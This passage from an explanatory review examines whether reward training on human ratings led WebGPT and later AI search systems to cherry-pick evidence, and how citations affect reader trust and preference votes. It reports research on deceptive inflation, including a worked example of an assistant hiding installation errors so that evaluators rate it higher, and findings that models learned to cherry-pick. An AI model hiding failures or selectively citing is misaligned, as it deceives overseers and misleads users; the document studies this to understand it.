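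The researchers then fact-checked the central or specific claims in each answer. They counted an answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims could not easily be verified. At all three model sizes, affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones. Nakano and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive" and say the sample was too small for definite conclusions. With about 20 answers per stance for each model, an accuracy rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only a large gap between stances would be distinguishable from chance.

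The researchers also recorded whether each answer explicitly affirmed or refuted the belief. An answer that first affirmed the belief and then called it a myth counted as refuting it. All the models refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. There was no clear evidence that the question's stance affected these results. If WebGPT had been choosing evidence to suit the person asking, questions that affirmed the belief would probably have drawn more answers that affirmed it.

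The drop in accuracy also has explanations that don't involve the reward. Many affirming questions are about details of something that never happened, such as how often the Illuminati meet under Denver airport, so a system that tries to answer will struggle to find anything verifiable to say. The neutral question, about what is underneath the airport, is much easier to answer. Searching for the words of an affirming question may also bring up pages written by believers, however the model was trained.

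Separating these explanations would have required testing the same model on the same questions with and without selection by the reward model. The experiment instead compared three systems that differed in both size and number of attempts, and all of them used the reward model. It therefore can't show that rewarding convincing references caused the inaccurate answers.

A second case study suggests that some one-sidedness existed before any optimization. The researchers collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from the largest model trained only by imitation. Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight said there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included at least one typically Western detail. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this slant could come from GPT-3's training data, internet search data, the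 contractors or the research team itself.

Of the 64 answers, the reward model scored highest one of the two saying that there is no typical *American* wedding. Neither this caveat nor the assumption that the question was about America kept the answer from ranking first. One answer to one question is very little evidence, but it fits the idea that labelers penalize errors they can see and overlook omissions.

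Larger and newer experiments support the narrower point that framing affects answers. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four language models evidence along with a hint at a candidate answer. When the models had neutral evidence and committed to an answer, they named the candidate 59% of the time if the hint was hedged and 82% if it was confident. With partial evidence, the figures were 30% and 53%. Confident wording raised the rate by 23 percentage points in both conditions, though the models followed the hint less often when the evidence was better. The experiments did not test WebGPT or how models choose references.

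No one at OpenAI measured cherry-picking itself, which would require comparing the passages WebGPT quoted with those it could have quoted. OpenAI released 19,578 of its answer comparisons, but the records contain only the question, quotes, answer and score, not the pages the model read but didn't quote. Chen and colleagues could use the quoted passages to show that WebGPT's sentences were supported, but no one can tell from the passages alone whether they were representative.

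Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show one way to make such a measurement in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They gave AI research agents a fixed set of documents for each question and scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. If every document counts equally, the average score of the whole set represents the conclusion a complete reading would support, and the average score of the documents an agent opened represents the conclusion its own reading would support. The difference between these averages measures how one-sided the agent's reading was.

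Xiao and colleagues describe how an early finding can lead an agent to run similar searches, open more supporting results and stop before it reaches the counterevidence. In their experiment, two models each searched for four rounds on 200 medical questions with 3,169 candidate studies. Listing supporting studies before opposing ones, instead of the reverse, changed the average of what the agents read by 0.24. The researchers' statistical correction, which uses the recorded probability of each choice and predicted scores for unread documents, reduced this change to 0.15.

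Their results show that the order of search results alone can make an agent's reading one-sided, even if every citation in its report is correct. Best-of-n could then select the one-sided reports. The study doesn't test whether training on people's preferences makes the problem worse. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their models learned to cherry-pick evidence. The study also measures distance from the available documents, which can themselves be one-sided, rather than from the truth.

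### When evaluators see only part of what happened

WebGPT's labelers reward an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyzes this general problem, which it calls partial observability. In an example close to WebGPT, ChatGPT reads web pages that its users don't see, and OpenAI may train on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

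Their model distinguishes between what happened and what the evaluator saw. For WebGPT, what happened would include every page WebGPT read and every passage it ignored, while the evaluator saw the answer and its references. The **true return** is the value the evaluator would place on the whole episode if they knew everything about it. Based on what they saw, the evaluator has a **belief**, which assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened. The **apparent return** is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

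Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually choose the episode with the higher apparent return, with probabilities that follow the same kind of curve as in WebGPT's reward model. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they reflected the true return. It therefore trains the system to maximize the apparent return, given unlimited data and provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

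Two kinds of error separate the apparent return from the true one. **Overestimation** is the amount by which an episode looks better than it was, and **underestimation** is the amount by which it looks worse. On average, for any way of behaving,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

A system shows **deceptive inflation** if, compared with some reference behavior, it increases both overestimation and its apparent return. It shows **overjustification** if it reduces underestimation but also lowers its true return. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did instead of discussing what to do next.

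Their main theorem compares the behavior that training favors with the behavior that is actually best. If the favored behavior is not actually best and training would not favor the best one, the favored behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because the favored behavior has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best behavior, so its overestimation must be larger or its underestimation smaller. Larger overestimation with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and smaller underestimation with a lower true return is overjustification.

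In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver, and the next step is to install CUDA, software that depends on it. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can stop there, install CUDA normally so that the log shows any error, or install it with a command that hides errors. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation is worth 11 in total, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

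Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, they will value the episode at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. That is better than −4, the value of admitting the failure.

| | Success | Failure: true value | Failure: apparent value | Average true return | Average apparent return |
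|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's choices selects the assistant that hides errors, even though the evaluator would prefer the other one if they could see everything. The evaluator overestimates the assistant that hides errors by 1.5, judging it at 4.5 when its true value is 3.0. They gave a reasonable probability to each explanation of a short log, and the assistant benefited from their uncertainty.

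More suspicion helps here, because training selects the honest installation if the evaluator thinks there is more than a five in six chance that a short log hides a failure. But too much suspicion can lead training to select a worse action, which is called overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, stopping after the driver is the best choice and is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure will rate stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator rates it correctly, so training selects the attempt.

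Cherry-picking corresponds to hiding errors. A labeler who sees three quotes for one side doesn't know whether WebGPT found nothing on the other side or found something and left it out. If the labeler assumes it found nothing, a cherry-picked answer looks better than it is. A labeler who assumes that WebGPT always leaves something out might reward answers padded with unimportant counterarguments. Lang and colleagues don't discuss WebGPT, so this comparison extends their argument.

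The theorem depends on strong assumptions, since real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened and no company has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator is unrealistic, though they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the model. Their experiments used a simulated evaluator and tasks as small as the installation example.

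In the model, the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system tended to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, because the apparent return would then equal the true return on average. WebGPT would gain no advantage from leaving out contrary evidence if labelers knew how often it did so and discounted its answers by the right amount. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. WebGPT's labelers had no way to learn how often it omitted such evidence, since the comparison interface never showed them what WebGPT had read.

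Another possible fix is to let the training algorithm correct for what evaluators can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave it the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best behavior in three of four test cases, but it still failed in the installation example above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding command, so the evaluator's choices don't show which one they would prefer, however many comparisons they make. Likewise, if a careful WebGPT run and a careless one end with the same answer and quotes, comparing them can't train the reward model to score the careful one higher.

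## Whether citations make readers trust answers too much

OpenAI paid labelers to look at WebGPT's references, but ordinary readers don't have to. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations make answers seem more authoritative and that this, combined with automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking), could lead people to rely on WebGPT too much, even though it makes fewer false statements than GPT-3.

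OpenAI saw the greatest danger in questions unlike those it had used for training, where WebGPT can make more mistakes than people do. Answers to these questions look like any others, with fluent prose and numbered references. OpenAI also pointed out that readers can easily check the sources and judge an answer for themselves. Citations might therefore make readers careless or help them catch errors, but OpenAI didn't test which happens. Its evidence for automation bias was a 2012 review from medical informatics, published long before there were chatbots that cite sources.

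### How a more accurate system can mislead more people

Trust is an attitude, such as how accurate or believable a reader thinks an answer is, while reliance is the behavior of adopting the answer or acting on it. Experimenters usually measure trust with ratings and reliance by checking whether people end up agreeing with the system. Someone may doubt an answer and still rely on it for lack of anything better. Appropriate reliance means adopting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and overreliance means adopting wrong ones.

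If 100 people each ask a question, the number misled is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share of those that readers believe. The figures below are invented.

| | Wrong answers | Share of answers believed | Readers misled | Readers correctly informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System without citations | 40 | 30% | 12 | 18 |
| System with citations | 25 | 80% | 20 | 60 |

The second system makes far fewer mistakes but misleads eight more people. It would mislead fewer people than the first only if readers believed less than 48% of its wrong answers. It also correctly informs 42 more people, which may outweigh the additional eight it misleads when the questions are trivia, but not when they are about drug doses.

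The table assumes that readers believe right and wrong answers equally often. If citations helped them tell the two apart, so that they believed 80% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the second system would mislead 10 people and still inform 60. The important question is therefore whether citations increase belief in correct answers more than in wrong ones, which can't be determined from average trust alone.

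### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each group saw answers with zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when participants hovered over them. Some participants got "valid" addresses, meaning the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

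Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance, so the extra citations seem to have added little trust. After adjusting for age, education, politics and similar factors, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

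Those two estimates imply that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Ding and colleagues say in their summary that trust increased even when the citations were random, but they report no test of this difference. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance. The analysis also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

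Much of the 0.27-point gap in trust between random and valid citations may reflect chance differences between the people in each group. Readers had to move the mouse over a citation number to see whether the address behind it was relevant, and they did so for only about one cited answer in ten. Even if every check of a random citation had lowered trust by a full point, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1.

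*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which gives a steadier estimate. The researchers showed 4,927 American adults nine answers written by Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. The questions included whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group read the answers with the references removed, and another read the same text with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answers were on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

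References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. These effects are small, but the answer text was identical, so the references must have caused them. The increase in trust was clear for only three of the nine questions.

Li and Aral also tested whether readers noticed bad references. For seven answers, they made a second version with one reference replaced by a broken link or an irrelevant page, and showed each participant some altered answers and some originals. Trust was 0.02 points lower for the altered answers, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. That may be right, but they changed only one reference per answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every link were bad.

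The study's strongest evidence of undeserved trust came from Google's system. Its answer about how governments fight *inflation* recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title revealed the mistake. Another of Google's answers misreported the ages at which adults need a booster shot, but the references made no clear difference to trust in that answer.

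A third group in the experiment saw the same answers presented as ordinary search results and was told that AI had not written them. This group was more willing to share the answers than people who believed AI had written them, so the experiment doesn't show that people defer to machines in general. If automation bias were simply a preference for whatever a machine produces, the people who believed AI had written the answers should have been more willing to share them.

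Neither experiment measured how much readers relied on the answers. A reader whose trust rating rises from 5.0 to 5.1 may or may not act differently, and a small average change could hide a larger change in trust for wrong answers.

### Citations and reliance on wrong answers

The best evidence for citations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, participants saw a response from Theta, a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The response could include an explanation about a paragraph long, three clickable sources, both or neither.

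The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two are calculated from them, and estimate how often readers would end up with the correct answer if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time. If a is Theta's accuracy, the estimate is

a × (agreement with correct answers) + (1 − a) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers).

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Readers correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Readers correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
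|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

Adding sources to a bare answer made people more likely to accept it when it was right and less likely to accept it when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong.

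WebGPT gave a paragraph and its sources together, which corresponds to the last row. Adding the sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. This is an improvement, but readers were still about as likely to accept a wrong answer as when they saw only the bare answer. On these figures, readers do better with the full format than with sources alone once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. That assumes people would treat a more accurate Theta the same way, which they might not.

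Sources also made wrong answers look better. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised the rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%, and people became more confident in their own final answers. Yet sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, so someone who had collected only the ratings might have concluded that sources were harmful.

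Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, presumably because the wrong answer often matched what participants already thought. The 78% therefore doesn't measure deference to AI alone. The comparison between responses with and without sources is still sound, because both used the same questions.

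The bigger limitation is how good the sources were. The researchers got them by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, to explain why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. So a reader who opened a source beneath a wrong answer had a good chance of finding that it contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it conflicted with its sources.

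When a model cherry-picks references, the passage it quotes beside a wrong answer supports that answer. Opening the source might then seem to confirm the mistake, especially if the reader looks only at the quoted part. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy, but they didn't test bad sources. Their study therefore shows only that good sources help readers catch an unreliable answer.

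People also missed contradictions they could have spotted without an outside source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself.

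### How often people check

Citations can only expose errors if readers look at them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had one. The study counted this as checking, though hovering showed only the web address, not the page. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. The share was a quarter among those shown one citation per answer and 58% among those shown five, so more citations may lead people to check more, even if they don't increase trust.

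Clicking was more common in the Theta experiment. Participants opened a source in about 26% of the cases where they could, but 189 of the 308 never opened one and 45 did so every time. The rate was 64% in an earlier study by the same team, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud in front of a researcher. People probably check sources more when someone is watching. Online experiments may also overstate how often people check at home, where nobody has asked them to get the answer right.

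When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Even those who opened a source were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Their theory, taken from the philosopher Annette Baier, is that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so doubt leads to checking. The data fit this, but they would also fit checking leading to doubt. However, people who had checked a random citation didn't rate the next few answers any lower, which counts against the second explanation. Seeing an irrelevant address seems to have taught them little about the system.

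Li and Aral found that people given references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, with most of the extra time on the first few. But an invalid reference in the first answer didn't lower their trust in that answer or in later ones.

### How much trust citations deserve

An unopened citation is evidence that an answer is right only if citations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Every WebGPT answer had at least one reference, so readers couldn't use the presence of a reference to tell good answers from bad ones. A reader could reasonably trust WebGPT more than GPT-3 because WebGPT had a better record. The extra trust that citations justify depends on how often they support the claims they are attached to.

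In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit of deployed products, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang measured citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall, the share of claims that citations fully support. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), they found that the systems frequently cited sources that did not support the claims.

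In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine search assistants and research agents in August 2025. Research agents run many searches and write long reports. The team asked each system 303 questions, split every answer into statements, downloaded the pages listed in the answer, and had an AI judge decide whether each page supported each statement. The table shows six of the systems.

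| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
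| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

These figures are less exact than they look. The judge's decisions correlated with human decisions at only 0.62 on 100 test cases. The team used GPT-5 by default for this kind of processing, so the judge came from the same family as the best-scoring system, though GPT-5's ordinary web search also scored worst for citation accuracy. For Gemini, the figure is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table.

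Perplexity's 97.5% is especially doubtful because it implies that almost none of the relevant statements in its reports had support. The reports averaged about six citations, and if 58% of them were accurate, an average report would have three or four supported statements. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations supported statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

Other audits report different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, systems and definition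 of a good citation, so the scores don't show whether products are getting better.

That paper's own experiments test whether the cited pages exist, which the others take for granted. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses were fabricated, so auditors who leave out pages they can't open will tend to overestimate reliability. Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of addresses that returned an error, mainly because they reasoned that readers couldn't have opened them either. Some of those pages may have been behind paywalls, but leaving them out would also have removed any fabricated addresses.

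A claim with a missing or wrong citation may still have support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one AI agent gathers material and passes it to another. A sentence in the final report may go beyond that material, which makes it at least partly a hallucination. It may instead rest on notes that never had a citation, or on notes whose citations the system dropped or copied only in part. The claim may then be sound, but the reader can't trace it.

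An audit also covers only one run of a system that may cite different pages the next time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* points out that earlier work on citation quality had not examined this variation. A score for one set of answers therefore only estimates the system's usual behavior, and audits rarely report the error in that estimate.

Chen and colleagues reported a 95% support rate for WebGPT, which compares well with these figures, but WebGPT wrote from a handful of short quotes. Later products summarize far more material, with less control over where each sentence comes from.

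Readers who don't check citations have to rely on the audited rate of support. If 79% of a system's citations support their claims, 21 in every 100 don't. In the two experiments, people looked at between 10% and 26% of citations. If they pick citations without regard to quality, they will look at between two and five of those 21. This estimate is rough, since doubtful claims probably attract more checks, but it suggests that readers don't check most unsupported citations.

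A reader who opened every citation still wouldn't see the one-sidedness reported in the last column of the table. Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked statements for either side of a debate, so one contrary statement was enough to pass. Their questions often leaned one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which invites a list of reasons. But GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements, and more than half of the reports on debate questions still left one side out. When the researchers asked it about the same debate from opposite directions, each answer was one-sided in favor of the side the question leaned toward.

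## What citations do to preference ratings and reward models

Trusting an answer is different from preferring it. A reader may trust two answers equally and prefer the shorter one, or doubt both and pick the one with better sources. The trust experiments mostly compared answers with references to answers without them. WebGPT's labelers compared two answers that both had references, so having references gave neither an advantage, though the number, variety and quality of those references could still favor one.

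Reward models learn from choices like these, so if labelers tend to choose the answer with more citations, the model will learn to give such answers higher scores. How much a citation helps an answer matters, and so does whether one that doesn't support its claim helps as much as one that does. OpenAI measured neither, but other researchers have since estimated both from thousands of votes on newer systems.

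### Votes in Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed votes from a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems, then chose the better answer, declared a tie or rejected both. The answers had clickable citations. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Its users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their questions asked for a single fact. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

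To find out what the votes had in common, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as WebGPT's reward model, with an extra term for a feature of the answers. If p is again the chance that A wins, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = s(A) − s(B) + γ × z.

Here s is the general strength of the system that wrote the answer, and z is A's lead over B on some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalized scale. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that lead is associated with winning, beyond what the strengths of the two systems would predict. If γ is zero, the feature makes no difference to the odds.

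The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, a modest effect. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is conventional, an answer with a one-unit lead in citations would beat an answer from an equally strong system about 55% of the time, and one with a two-unit lead would win about 60% of the time. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer with a one-unit lead in length would win about 58% of the time.

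Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the claims next to them. They downloaded more than 20,000 pages cited in 780 conversations and used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split the answers into pairs of claims and links and to label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

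People who never open a citation can't tell a supporting page from an irrelevant one, and earlier experiments found that most citations go unopened. The lack of an effect for contradicting citations is harder to interpret, because voters who never check should reward those too. Some voters may have noticed the contradictions, or the contradictions may have been too rare to produce a measurable effect.

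The researchers found that the "irrelevant" label also covered links to loosely related pages, invented connections, and claims that went slightly beyond the source. A voter who opened one of these pages might still have accepted the citation. Human experts checked only a subset of the AI model's labels. If the model confused the two labels at random, its mistakes would have pulled the two coefficients together and made voters look less discerning than they were.

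Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely correlational". Length is the most obvious confounding factor, because longer answers have room for more citations, and the researchers seem to have estimated the coefficients for length and number of citations in separate models. As a rough illustration, if citations had no effect of their own but had a correlation of 0.6 with length, the preference for longer answers would produce a citation coefficient of about 0.2, close to the one they found. Answers with more citations may also be better researched, and voters may have preferred them for that reason.

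A reward model trained on preference ratings can't separate the effect of citations from the effect of the research behind them. If careful research tends to produce both better answers and more citations, the model may reward the citations themselves. The system that answers questions could then raise its score by adding citations without doing any more research.

With the number of citations held fixed, voters also slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites (0.073), blogs and community forums (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The lower ratings for Wikipedia may have been reasonable, because in the rejected answers that the researchers read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for a question about current events. A reward model that learned only the average preference could still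 penalize citing Wikipedia on questions where it is the best source.

The researchers came closest to an experiment when they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On a general chat site, where they turned off inline citations to avoid biasing votes, the version with search won 143 comparisons and lost 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat the version without it by 126 to 90. The questions and opponents also differed between the two sites, so the citations may not explain the change.

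### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, gave them an hour of training, and collected 20,832 votes. For each question, two AI models received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and each wrote an answer with citations. The team removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, which can sway voters.

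They used nearly the same statistical model as Search Arena, and the two sets of coefficients are quite different.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting ones) |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported their claims and penalized those that didn't. An AI model again judged whether citations supported the claims, so these figures have some of the same weaknesses, but labeling errors can't easily explain their opposite signs.

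Even when raters check citations carefully, a reward model trained on their ratings may not learn to tell good citations from bad ones. If the model's input contains only the answer, with citations given as authors' names and years, a supporting citation can look identical to an irrelevant one. The model can then learn only the average value of a citation. WebGPT's reward model was better able to distinguish them because its input included the quoted passages.

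In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé III and colleagues (2026) later used the same data to separate several features that usually occur together. They analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter chose a winner. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets the baseline and the size of each effect vary between groups, such as AI models, subjects and types of question. The model estimated the effects of citations while holding fixed the answers' length and unique content, which is how much of an answer the other one doesn't cover.

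They also distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon's index:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different papers score 3, and eight citations to one paper score 0. Sixteen citations, two to each of eight papers, also score 3.

An answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while the same lead in number of citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win. The first result is fragile, since its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points, but the second is well below zero. The researchers who voted seem to have liked answers that drew on more papers and disliked answers that cited the same papers repeatedly.

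Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training. Answers gained 11.7 points from a one-standard-deviation lead in diversity and lost 6.5 from the same lead in citations. They also lost 10.1 points when their numbered citations didn't match the reference list. But all 169 comparisons were between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis had no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If people preferred one model, that preference could show up as an effect of the features that set its answers apart.

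### Why the studies disagree about the number of citations

On a common scale, a one-standard-deviation lead in citations corresponded to about 5 points in Search Arena, about 1 point in SciArena's own analysis, and −3.5 points in the analysis by Hou and colleagues. The scale is approximate because a standard deviation is a different number of citations on each site. SciArena's own figure helps in comparing the other two because it shares a method with the Search Arena figure and a source of votes with Hou and colleagues' figure.

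The drop from 5 points to 1 must come mostly from differences between the sites, including who voted. Anyone could vote on Search Arena, while SciArena's voters were trained researchers who may have recognized the papers. Access to the sources doesn't explain the difference, since voters on both sites could look them up. One group may have looked them up more often, but neither study reports this.

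Citation counts also meant different things on the two sites. Search Arena's systems searched the open web, so an answer with more citations probably came from a system that had read more pages. SciArena's two models always worked from the same 30 passages, so an extra citation showed only that the model had chosen to add one. A voter could reasonably treat the number of citations as a sign of effort on Search Arena and ignore it on SciArena.

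Question type probably doesn't explain the difference between Search Arena and SciArena. In Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for questions that asked for analysis and had no significant effect for practical guidance. Most of SciArena's questions asked about concepts, recent progress or open problems in a field, which are closer to analysis, so question type should have made the effect larger in SciArena.

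The fall from 1 point to −3.5 comes mainly from the controls, although Hou and colleagues also used fewer of the votes. Answers with more citations usually have more diverse ones too, so an analysis that only counts citations attributes the effect of diversity to their number. Similarly, length had a positive coefficient in SciArena's own analysis but no significant effect once Hou and colleagues held content and citations fixed. Voters apparently preferred longer answers for the extra information in them.

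Search Arena's positive coefficient may therefore reflect a preference for varied sources or fuller answers rather than for citations themselves. Its votes are public, so fitting the second analysis to them would show how much of the 0.209 remains. Search Arena also found that irrelevant citations did as well as supporting ones, which would be harder to explain this way because an irrelevant citation doesn't add useful information.

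### Training models on where people want citations

People also have preferences about which statements need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people which sentence in a pair should have a citation. The 6,000 sentences came from Wikipedia, where editors had tagged them with problems such as vagueness, bias, jargon or a missing medical source. The researchers grouped 19 of these tags into eight categories and paired sentences from different categories. After they removed broken sentences, 2,596 pairs judged by 402 people remained.

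People most often wanted citations for medical statements, which they chose over vague statements 76% of the time and over unclear ones 66% of the time. Eleven language models were tested on the same choices. The smallest, with a billion parameters, matched people's choices 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the best, from DeepSeek, matched them 62.7% of the time.

The models differed from people in systematic ways. Meta's Llama 70B chose sentences that editors had marked "citation needed" 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. It chose sentences with a person's name 41.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people. Mistral Small chose sentences with numbers 48.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people, though GPT-5 almost matched people at 61.6%.

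Ando and Harada suggest that models lean toward "citation needed" sentences because their training data contained so many of them, and treat this as a bias to correct. But experienced Wikipedia editors had judged that those sentences needed a source, so a model that agrees with the editors more than with paid participants isn't obviously wrong, and whether it is aligned with human preferences depends on which group it is compared with.

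The researchers then trained five of the models on about 1,200 of the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response than the other, without a separate reward model. They tested the trained models on about 1,300 other pairs. Agreement with people rose by 11.8% for the one-billion-parameter Llama, 9.1% for the three-billion version and 9.7% for Mistral Large, and fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and 0.2% for Mistral Small. These changes are relative, so an 11.8% gain on a rate of 50% is about 6 percentage points.

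The training therefore helped mainly where agreement was low, though Mistral Large is an exception. It's hard to say how much higher agreement could have gone, because each pair had only one judge and the study doesn't show how often two people would agree. People also chose close to evenly between many of the categories, so an agreement rate in the low 60s could be near the limit.

These results show that modest amounts of preference data can change which sentences a model selects for citation. They don't show whether its citations would be good, because participants never saw a source. The training taught the models where people expect a citation, but nothing about whether the citation supports the sentence.

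### AI judges

Developers often use AI models instead of people to compare answers because AI judgments are cheaper and faster. Any biases in those judgments then pass into the reward model. On 2,000 SciArena comparisons, the best AI judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the same winner as the human voter 65.1% of the time. A second researcher who re-judged a sample of SciArena votes agreed with the original voter 82% of the time.

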